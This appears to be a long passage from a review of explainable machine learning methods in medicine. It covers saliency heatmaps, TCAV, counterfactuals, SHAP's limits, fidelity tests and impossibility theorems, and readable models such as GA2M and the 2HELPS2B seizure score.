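A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one value inside the calculation changes slightly. Software can work backwards through a network to obtain the gradients for all pixels in one pass, which is much faster than covering patches one by one. The simplest gradient heatmap colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. It shows fine detail, but Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that such maps hardly change with the category being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" was nearly identical to the map for "dog". A radiologist with an X-ray that might show either of two diseases would have the same difficulty telling which areas supported which disease.

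Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In a convolutional network, the usual type for images, this layer consists of many small grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to every cell and averages these gradients over each feature map Aₖ to get one weight, αₖ. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative results with zero:

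heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 5, the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the heatmap shows some colour. Where the values are 0 and 5, the sum is −1 and the heatmap shows nothing. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative sums because they want only the regions that support the diagnosis, and without this step the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. A radiologist therefore can't tell from the heatmap whether any part of the image counted against the diagnosis.

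Finally, the software enlarges the grid and lays it over the image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. The enlargement gives the coloured area its smooth edges. Such a map can mark a region of the lung but can't trace the border of a small nodule. Grad-CAM is faster than occlusion, which takes 196 runs of the model at the same resolution. Grad-CAM takes one run and part of a backward pass, and the two methods gave very similar maps in the cat and dog example.

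### Concept-based explanations

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which feature of that part. Colour over the heart might reflect the heart's size, its outline or a pacemaker wire. Even the location can be hard to judge. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) showed 50 people heatmaps and asked how much a network relied on a picture and how much on its caption. Participants correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

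TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures whether a network is sensitive to a concept that the user chooses. For example, an eye doctor might choose laser scars on the retina and collect images that show them, along with a set of random images. The software records the network's internal values for both sets at one layer, then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the scar images.

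Next, the software takes every image of one class, such as severe retinal disease, and calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for the class. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which it would. If the step raises the class score for 180 of 200 images, the TCAV score is 0.9. Even a random set of images produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random images. They keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

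They tested the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) on a scale of 0 to 4. For grade 4, the concepts doctors use for the diagnosis scored high, and an irrelevant concept scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade also scored fairly high. This matched the network's frequent error of classifying grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance for grade 1.

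This finding is more useful than a coloured area on a retina because it identifies something the developers can try to correct. But it describes a whole class of images and doesn't explain any one patient's grade. The score also doesn't measure the size of each effect, so a score of 0.9 could mean that the concept makes a tiny difference in nearly every image. The method can find only concepts somebody thought to test, though Imrie and colleagues mention work on finding concepts automatically.

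### Similar cases

A clinician may find it easier to judge a prediction by looking at past patients. In a common version, the software finds the past patients whose internal values in the network are closest to the new patient's. It then shows the clinician those patients' images or records and what happened to them. For our patient, the display might show that 10 of the 20 most similar past patients needed intensive care.

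Imrie and colleagues point out that a hospital can choose which examples are used. If a model was developed elsewhere, clinicians can use their own patients or textbook cases to explain it. The examples also help clinicians check the model. If the supposedly similar patients look clinically different, the model may have a flaw. If the model was wrong about those patients, it may also be wrong about the current one.

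It is often unclear why a model treats two patients as similar. Its internal values for two X-rays might be close because both show fluid around the lung or because the same portable scanner took them. SimplEx, a method that Imrie and colleagues describe, tries to solve this by also showing how important each feature is in the similar examples. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that examples help only if people can read them. A radiologist can compare two X-rays at a glance, but not two lists of several hundred laboratory values.

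Influence functions find the training examples whose removal would change the prediction most. They can help a developer trace an error back to wrongly labelled images. Some networks have stored examples or named concepts built in, so the explanation is part of the model rather than post hoc.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turns this definition into a search. The developer chooses a target output y′, and the software looks for an altered patient x′ that minimises

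λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the real patient and d is the distance between the real and the altered patient. The software increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. It calculates d by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between patients, then adding up the results. Measuring distance this way tends to produce changes in only a few inputs.

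The paper applies this method to a small network that predicts diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight inputs, with a target risk score of 0.5. One woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. Another woman's glucose and insulin levels would both have had to change. The user sees only a sentence like this and doesn't need to know anything about the network.

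For our patient, with the alarm threshold at 25%, two answers are valid. The alarm would not have gone off if her blood pressure had been normal (20%), or if her lactate had been normal (15%). Which one the software finds first depends on the distance measure. Suppose her blood pressure is 30 units below normal and typically varies by 15, while her lactate is 3 units above normal and typically varies by 1. Dividing each gap by the typical variation gives distances of 2 and 3, so the software reports blood pressure. A doctor who sees only this answer might think that lactate played no part. The paper recommends offering several different counterfactuals, which would prevent this mistake.

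The search can also produce impossible patients. In a test on law students' grades, where the data coded race as 0 or 1, the search produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0 until the researchers restricted it. A medical developer would have to exclude changes such as a lower age or fewer past pregnancies. For images, the smallest change that alters the output is often a barely visible noise pattern, which is useless to a radiologist, so the search has to be limited to realistic images.

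### What attributions don't say about causes and treatment

SHAP gives our patient's high lactate 25 points when the reference is a patient with neither sign. If her lactate were normal, the model's prediction would fall by 35 points, though a doctor might read the 25 points as the drop in her risk. Her actual risk might not fall at all, because high lactate is often a result of poor circulation, and a drug that removed the lactate without improving the circulation might do nothing for her.

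The shares also don't show why she is ill. A patient with a severe infection and a patient with internal bleeding can both have low blood pressure and high lactate. This model would give them the same risk and the same bars, although they need different treatment. A feature attribution describes how the patient's inputs move the model's output away from a chosen reference. The doctor needs other evidence, such as further tests and clinical trials, to find out what caused the illness or what a treatment would do.

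Counterfactuals have the same limit. Imrie and colleagues note that they can be seen as causal for the model, since changing the input changes the output, but that they may not hold for the patient. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* doesn't use a causal model, and suggests that doctors choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals based on one.

Even the direction of an effect can mislead, as in the pneumonia model where asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. *cc-Shapley* (2026) constructs an example in which a carbohydrate-rich breakfast gets a negative share in a prediction of diabetes, as if it protected against the disease. The share is more likely negative because a large breakfast temporarily raises blood sugar, so a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes in someone who has just eaten one.

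Some researchers try to build causal knowledge into the shares. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses one algorithm to infer from the data which inputs affect which others, uses another to estimate how strongly, and then calculates the shares. This addresses a weakness of ordinary SHAP, but the shares can only be as good as the inferred causal links, which are hard to establish even for a few familiar inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, for example, calls it extremely challenging to describe accurately how the number of pregnancies, age and body mass index depend on one another.

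## Do these explanations describe the model correctly?

An explanation can describe a model correctly even if it is a poor guide to causes and treatment. Anyone can check an explanation of the two-sign model of intensive care risk against the four numbers that fully describe that model. No similarly short description exists for a chest X-ray network with millions of parameters, and developers use heatmaps because they don't already know why the network produced each output. Researchers therefore have to test a heatmap's fidelity to the network indirectly.

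They also have to consider how a user will read the explanation. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into the evidence from the model and the meaning a person gives it. SHAP's 25 points for our patient's high lactate are correct by SHAP's own definition, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that the model's predicted risk would fall by 25 points if the patient's lactate were normal. A test that checks only the arithmetic would miss this mistake.

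### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that works even when nobody knows the true reasons for a model's output. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and redrew the heatmap for the same image after each step. Randomising the weights destroys everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same can't describe what it learned.

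The team randomised one of the networks, which recognises objects in photographs, in 17 stages. Plain gradient heatmaps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights changed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient heatmap that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave the same picture however many layers the team had randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies this picture by the Grad-CAM map, also stayed the same.

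In another version of the test, the team shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. If a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations could not be about the link between scan and diagnosis. With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which an unsuspecting viewer would find reasonable.

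Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. On an X-ray, such a heatmap would outline the ribs, the heart and any nodule, regardless of what the network had used, and a radiologist might assume the network had relied on the nodule.

A method that fails this test cannot help find a model's faults. Passing shows much less, because even a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of colours would pass. New weights would give a new pattern. The result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on a different task, and Guided Backpropagation passed. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), methods that failed the original test had done well on other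 measures of quality, so a good score on one test is weak evidence that a method describes the model correctly.

### Deleting the inputs ranked highest

Another test checks how an explanation ranks the inputs. The software deletes the highest-ranked input, runs the model, deletes the next one, and so on. If the ranking is right, the model's output should fall faster than when the software deletes inputs in random order. Adebayo and colleagues credit Samek, Montavon and their co-workers with this kind of test for heatmaps.

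SHAP ranks our patient's lactate above her blood pressure. Setting lactate to normal lowers her predicted risk more than setting blood pressure to normal does, so the ranking passes this test. But the test checks only the order, so the explanation would pass whether the shares for lactate and blood pressure were 25 and 20 or 44 and 1.

A correct explanation can also fail a deletion test. For the model that predicts pneumonia from a shadow in either lung, a heatmap that marks both shadows is correct, but deleting only one doesn't change the output. With images, the software also has to fill the deleted patch. A grey square over a lung is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall just because the image is unusual. The test gives occlusion an unfair advantage, because occlusion itself ranks patches by deleting them.

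### Explaining a model whose reasons are known

Developers can reduce this uncertainty by testing an explanation method on a model they already understand, such as a linear model, whose weights they can read directly. Adebayo and colleagues show that the plain gradient of a linear model is exactly these weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applies a similar idea to networks. Its images contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. The researchers trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, so they knew which object determined each answer. The heatmaps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of an untrained network.

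This is better evidence of fidelity than the randomisation test offers, but it is limited. The researchers knew which object mattered but not which part of it. Success with two separate objects also gives little assurance that a method will work on an X-ray, where a faint shadow may lie behind a rib. A method may do well on a transparent model because the model is simple.

### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

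In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight heatmap methods in several ways. They trained networks on two public collections of chest X-rays, with 10,675 images for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 14,863 for pneumonia, and kept a tenth of each for testing. Pneumothorax is outlined in the images, and pneumonia is marked with boxes. The team scored how well each heatmap matched these markings using the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. A map scores well if it covers the disease and little else.

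They compared the heatmaps with networks trained specifically to locate the disease. They also averaged all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation data, which gives the same map for every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
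| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average map does not use the patient's X-ray, yet it beat seven of the eight methods for pneumonia and was significantly better than four of them for pneumothorax. With two methods, heatmaps from a network with random weights located pneumonia better than those from the trained network.

Five methods failed the weight randomisation test on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images. A method passed if randomising the network's weights changed its map more than switching to a different X-ray typically did. Guided Backpropagation passed here, although it had failed on photographs. XRAI, which highlights regions instead of single pixels, failed the test on both collections, but it matched the markings best, so a hospital that chose the method with the most sensible-looking maps would probably have picked it.

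Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the heatmaps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the heatmap methods scored between 0.176 and 0.643 for pneumothorax, while two networks trained to locate the disease scored 0.976. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of an image, so the low scores don't necessarily mean the heatmaps were wrong.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested how well heatmaps locate findings compared with radiologists. All seven methods did worse than the radiologists on ten common findings, according to a news report, Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small or complex-shaped findings, as we would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the model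 was more confident. Clinicians would therefore tend to get the worst maps when the model is uncertain, which is when they most need help.

Some newer results look much better. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps for 912 CT images had an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. The maps missed or barely marked only three to five lesions, typically ones under 3 mm or with low contrast.

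However, a good match with the outlines is evidence of plausibility, not fidelity. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, point out that a heatmap which correctly outlines fluid around the lung is a poor explanation if the network relied on something else. Their own network divides an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores, so a map of these scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Although this map is exact, its highest point fell inside radiologists' outlines only 48.5% of the time on average, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM applied to a conventional network. The patches may be too coarse for small findings, or the network may have used evidence elsewhere in the image, in which case a map that always highlighted the disease would have misrepresented what the network used.

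Many developers don't even check whether their explanations are plausible. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies and reports that radiologists or other experts had not evaluated most of the heatmaps. The review was carelessly prepared, with drafting notes left in the published text, so this is only a rough indication.

### When explanations disagree

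Occlusion and SHAP gave our patient's two signs different numbers, and changing the reference patient reversed the signs' order in SHAP. All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A doctor who saw two of them without knowing what each measures would reasonably think that one must be wrong.

Sometimes it isn't clear which explanation to prefer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an example from *The many Shapley values for model explanation* in which SHAP disagrees with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. The example doesn't show which method is right.

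Agreement between methods can also mislead. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that two methods, ε-LRP and DeepLift, are under certain conditions equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. Under those conditions, matching heatmaps from all three methods would not be independent evidence, because the methods do the same calculation.

Retraining a model can change its explanations too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the earlier example of two closely correlated blood tests, A and B, one model may rely more on A while an equally accurate model relies more on B. A faithful ranking would put A first for one model and B first for the other, so it wouldn't be stable, while a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of the models. A ranking can be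 both faithful and stable only if it is incomplete, leaving A and B unranked against each other. The proof assumes only that such pairs of models exist, which is the Rashomon effect. Developers can report A and B as a group, a less detailed explanation that won't reverse when they retrain the model.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Suppose a doctor has the SHAP values for one patient and wants to know whether the predicted risk would rise or fall if the patient's heart rate went up slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that she can't, in general, work this out from the values. The proof covers any method with two properties:

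- **Completeness.** The shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference group. (*The Attribution Impossibility* uses the word differently, for a ranking that leaves no pair undecided.)
- **Linearity.** If the inputs don't interact, each input gets the share it would get if its part of the model stood alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients or LIME.

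For example, a model whose only input is heart rate might predict a 30% risk for a patient whose heart rate is 110, when its average prediction is 20%. Completeness then requires heart rate's share to be 10 points. Two such models can have the same average and give her the same prediction, even if risk rises with heart rate around 110 in one and falls in the other, because their predictions for other patients can offset the difference. Heart rate's share is 10 points in both models, so it doesn't show whether her predicted risk would rise or fall if her heart rate increased slightly.

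Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any share and any behaviour near the patient, there is a model with both. It follows that every rule for guessing the behaviour from the share satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that it rules the behaviour out when the model doesn't. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

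The theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough, which is true of most neural networks but not of linear models. It also assumes that the inputs have more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover our yes/no example, and that the reference group includes values outside the small range in question. Most importantly, it concerns the worst case. It shows that the SHAP values alone can't rule out that SHAP is misleading about a particular trained network, but not that it actually is.

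To test this in practice, the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They found the right answers by changing one input at a time and running the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. None of the datasets contained patient data, and the image tests measured the effect of single pixels, which radiologists would not be interested in. The results for tables are more worrying for medicine, because hospitals use SHAP on tables of laboratory values and vital signs.

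Researchers have already drawn the kind of medical conclusion that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the entry criteria for cancer trials, and took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that even a Shapley value of zero does not necessarily imply this lack of effect. Liu and colleagues may still be right about the criteria, but they would need to remove each one and recalculate to find out.

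### Can explanations expose a fault?

Heatmaps have helped developers find real faults. In the COVID-19 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, they drew attention to the laterality markers, and Wienholt and colleagues note that some of the networks also relied on opaque areas at the image borders. The heatmaps only raised the suspicion, and the evidence came from swapping the markers between images and watching the predictions change.

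A network's reliance on a laterality marker is easy to spot because the marker occupies one small area and clearly has nothing to do with infection. Suppose the network had instead relied on the graininess of images from one hospital's scanner. The grain would be everywhere, including in the lungs, so even a faithful heatmap could colour the lungs and look reassuring.

The experiments on eight datasets included a simple version of this problem, in which the user had to use an input's share to decide whether small changes to that input affected the output. SHAP again did little better than guessing. A heatmap that highlights the lungs is therefore poor evidence that the model has no shortcuts, although one that highlights a marker is a good reason to investigate. Adebayo and colleagues also cite attacks that manipulate explanations, so a developer could build an unfair model whose explanations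 make it look fair.

### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. A developer who suspects the model relies on a watermark can change the watermark many times and record the output, much as the COVID-19 team did with the markers.

The paper gives a guarantee for this approach. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and the developer wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By the paper's formula, five runs at randomly chosen values would detect at least 92% of such effects, with no false alarms. Testing ten inputs together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the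 output can change, which developers may not have for a large network.

Someone still has to suspect the feature that the model is using. Physicians could help with this. Developers could use a generative model, which produces realistic images, to alter an X-ray until the prediction changed. Physicians would then describe the differences, and might notice a change in texture that no heatmap could show. But the generative model might alter several things at once or fail to reproduce the feature that affected the prediction, so developers would have to test each description separately.

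### Explanations with a guarantee

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of a patient's findings that guarantees the model's decision, so any other patient with those findings gets the same decision, whatever the rest of their data. In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) propose using such explanations to check whether a model relies on the symptoms that clinicians consider decisive.

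This method shows the interaction that SHAP's bars don't. Neither of our patient's signs is enough to set off the alarm alone, so her only abductive explanation contains both. The model without an interaction gave the same bars, but either sign is enough to set off its alarm, so there are two abductive explanations, one for each sign.

The guarantee is easy to check for a linear score. The software sets every other input to its least favourable value and checks whether the score still crosses the threshold. In a model with many interactions, the least favourable value of one input depends on the others, so the search can become enormous. Sonna and Grastien tested logistic regression, another simple classifier and a single-layer neural network on datasets of 303 to 1,242 cases. They first converted every input to yes or no, so a patient just above a cut-off counts the same as one far above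 it.

Abductive explanations may be hard to use even when the software can find them. One patient can have many, and a clinician who sees only one may wrongly think the other findings didn't matter. On an X-ray, the smallest set of pixels that guarantees an output might be thousands of scattered dots that would mean nothing to a radiologist, even though the explanation would be perfectly faithful to the model.

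## Can an accurate clinical model be built to be readable?

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends building an interpretable model from the start instead of trying to explain a black box. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from what the model does.

Rudin also gives reasons for preferring readable models that would hold even if explanations of black boxes were faithful. Doctors often know something about a patient that isn't in the data, and they can only allow for it if they know what the model already includes. Judges have the same problem with COMPAS, which ignores how serious the current crime is. They are supposed to account for this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it's left out. A black box with a separate explanation also leaves developers with two models to debug. Finally, longer forms are more likely to contain typing mistakes.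 If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 10% of forms with ten entries. This objection also applies to readable models that need many entries.

Rudin argues, against the belief of many researchers, that a model can be readable without being less accurate, especially on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. She had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but this is one researcher's experience.

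Rudin concedes that companies have little reason to build readable models. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, but a company would struggle to charge for it. She thinks only policy can change this.

### Additive models

A logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so each extra year of age adds the same amount to the score at 30 as at 80. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the weight with a curve:

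g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted risk, β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for input xⱼ, learned from the data. For a yes/no outcome such as death, g turns the risk p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). To get a prediction, we read one value off each curve, add these values to the baseline and convert the total back to a probability.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used an extended version called GA2M, which adds terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of inputs. A doctor can view each pair's term as a coloured grid. The software first fits the single-input curves, then ranks all the pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best few. Their model used 46 inputs to predict death from pneumonia and kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

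The table shows values from its age curve. The last column is the predicted risk if the baseline is 10% and the patient's other terms add up to zero.

| Age | Value on the curve | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 | 7.8% |
| 70 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 82 | +0.20 | 12.0% |
| 86 | +0.35 | 13.6% |

The curve is flat up to age 50, climbs slowly to 66 and then steeply, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 may have changed patients' activity, insurance or willingness to seek care. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the data. Above 100 the curve falls, probably because there were so few patients that old. In later slides, Caruana (2022) corrects this by not allowing the curve to fall.

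Other curves revealed oddities in the records. The heart rate curve showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The team investigated and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because the dataset coded every normal heart rate as 0.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia data came from an American project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, the project's neural networks had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

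The researchers also tried a method that learns readable rules. One of its rules was the pattern Lipton cites, that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death. Hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

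The researchers chose logistic regression over the more accurate networks. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight. They could have corrected the networks too, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

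Two decades later, the GA2M learned the asthma pattern again from 14,199 patients. A developer can delete the term, or an expert can redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The software shifts each term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the 1990s project hadn't recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patterns have the same cause as the asthma one.

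Testing wouldn't have revealed that the asthma rule is a fault, because the test patients had received the same intensive care, so the rule made the predictions more accurate. The readable form only exposed the rule, and recognizing the fault took someone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Whether the rule is a fault also depends on how people use the model. In his 2022 slides, Caruana points out that the original model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under ordinary care.

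Deleting the term only partly fixes the model, which then gives asthma no weight even though it is dangerous without treatment. An expert who redraws the term must get the right value from outside the data, because the data contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. Related inputs such as wheezing may also carry part of the same pattern.

### A seizure score from method to bedside

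Some critically ill patients have seizures with no visible signs. Doctors detect them with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Continuous recording requires scarce equipment and staff, so hospitals must decide which patients to monitor and for how long.

In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) built a seizure risk score from 5,427 EEG recordings at three American hospitals. Developers often make such scores by fitting a regression and rounding the weights, which can distort the predicted risks. The team instead used RiskSLIM, which searches directly for the best logistic regression with at most six inputs and whole-number weights between −10 and 10. Under the same restrictions, a standard regression method ranked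 patients equally well, but its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by an average of 8.9%, compared with 2.7% for RiskSLIM.

The result is called 2HELPS2B, and its name is a reminder of the items.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Repeating discharges on one side or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
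| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| A previous seizure, including a recent suspected one | 1 |

The predicted risks match the formula 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)), so a score of 3 means a risk of 50%, but clinicians only need the table.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium.

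| Score | Predicted risk | Observed in 2017 study | Observed in 2020 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 (or more, in 2020) | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The calibration error rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, still under the 5% limit the team had set for clinical use, and the AUC fell from 0.819 to 0.804. In both studies, the score underestimated the risk for patients with 2 points. One of the six centres, Emory University, had also supplied patients for the 2017 study. Its 201 patients in the new study were different people, so they test the score at a later time but not in a new place. The researchers worked from existing records and counted a finding as absent if the report didn't mention it.

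A specialist calculates the score after the first hour of recording. That hour is enough for a patient with no points, but the team recommends 12 hours for one point and at least 24 hours for two or more. For example, a patient with a brain haemorrhage and repeating discharges on one side gets one point, and a recent episode of arm twitching would add a second. If doctors follow this advice, the chance of missing a seizure over the next 72 hours is 3% to 4% in each group.

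The University of Texas Medical Branch put the score into its EEG reports at three campuses. Many of the doctors who order EEGs at its community hospitals aren't epilepsy specialists. According to *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, the score gave them clearer guidance on seizure risk and how long to keep recording. This is the staff's own account of a quality improvement project, so it is weaker evidence than a trial.

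The score is short, so people can easily use it in new settings. QxMD's online calculator, *2HELPS2B Score*, warns that the score doesn't apply after cardiac arrest. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tried it on 670 routine EEGs in Taiwan. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* looked for links between the score and recovery or death, but warns doctors against using the score alone to predict either. People can add up the points just as easily for a purpose that nobody has validated, so a readable score needs a clear statement of its purpose as much as a black box does.

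The arithmetic of 2HELPS2B is transparent, but five of its six items depend on a specialist's reading of the EEG, and these readings aren't always consistent. When specialists and trained annotators classified similar EEG patterns for a different project, pairs of them agreed only 52% of the time on average.

### Networks with readable parts

A neural network could identify which of the EEG findings are present and pass them to 2HELPS2B. The whole system would be a concept bottleneck model, in which a network first estimates a list of named concepts from the raw image or signal, and a simple model then calculates the output from those concepts alone. TCAV looks for a concept in a network after training, but developers build the concepts into a concept bottleneck model. A doctor who disagrees with the network's estimate of a concept can change it and see how the output changes. However, someone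 has to label the training cases for every concept, and the first stage remains a black box.

The concepts may also carry information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the first stage reports fluid around the lung as a number between 0 and 1, and the second stage multiplies this number by 10. If two X-rays from different hospitals' scanners show the same amount of fluid, the network might report 0.90 for one and 0.95 for the other because of the scanners. The difference adds half a point to the log odds, which raises the odds by about 65%. A radiologist would see "fluid" marked as present in both cases and wouldn't suspect a shortcut. Rounding every concept to yes or no removes this signal, but it also discards uncertainty about faint findings.

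Prototype networks compare a new case with stored examples. In Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, the network classifies 50-second EEG samples as a seizure, one of four seizure-like patterns or something else. It works as follows:

1. A feature extractor, which is an ordinary neural network, turns the sample into a list of 1,275 numbers.
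2. The software compares this list with those of the prototypes, real EEG samples that training has selected as typical. Some prototypes represent a mixture of two patterns.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a number for how strongly that prototype counts towards a pattern. A similarity of 0.911 and a connection of 0.430 give 0.392.
4. It adds up the results for each pattern and converts the totals into probabilities.

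The clinician sees the most similar prototypes with their scores, and can also see how experts voted on each one. The prediction comes directly from these prototypes, whereas the similar past cases shown in a post hoc explanation may have played no part in the model's prediction. Barnett and colleagues therefore claim perfect fidelity, but this holds only for the last three steps. They acknowledge that a clinician still has to guess which qualities of the signal made two samples similar, since the feature extractor is as hard to read as any other network.

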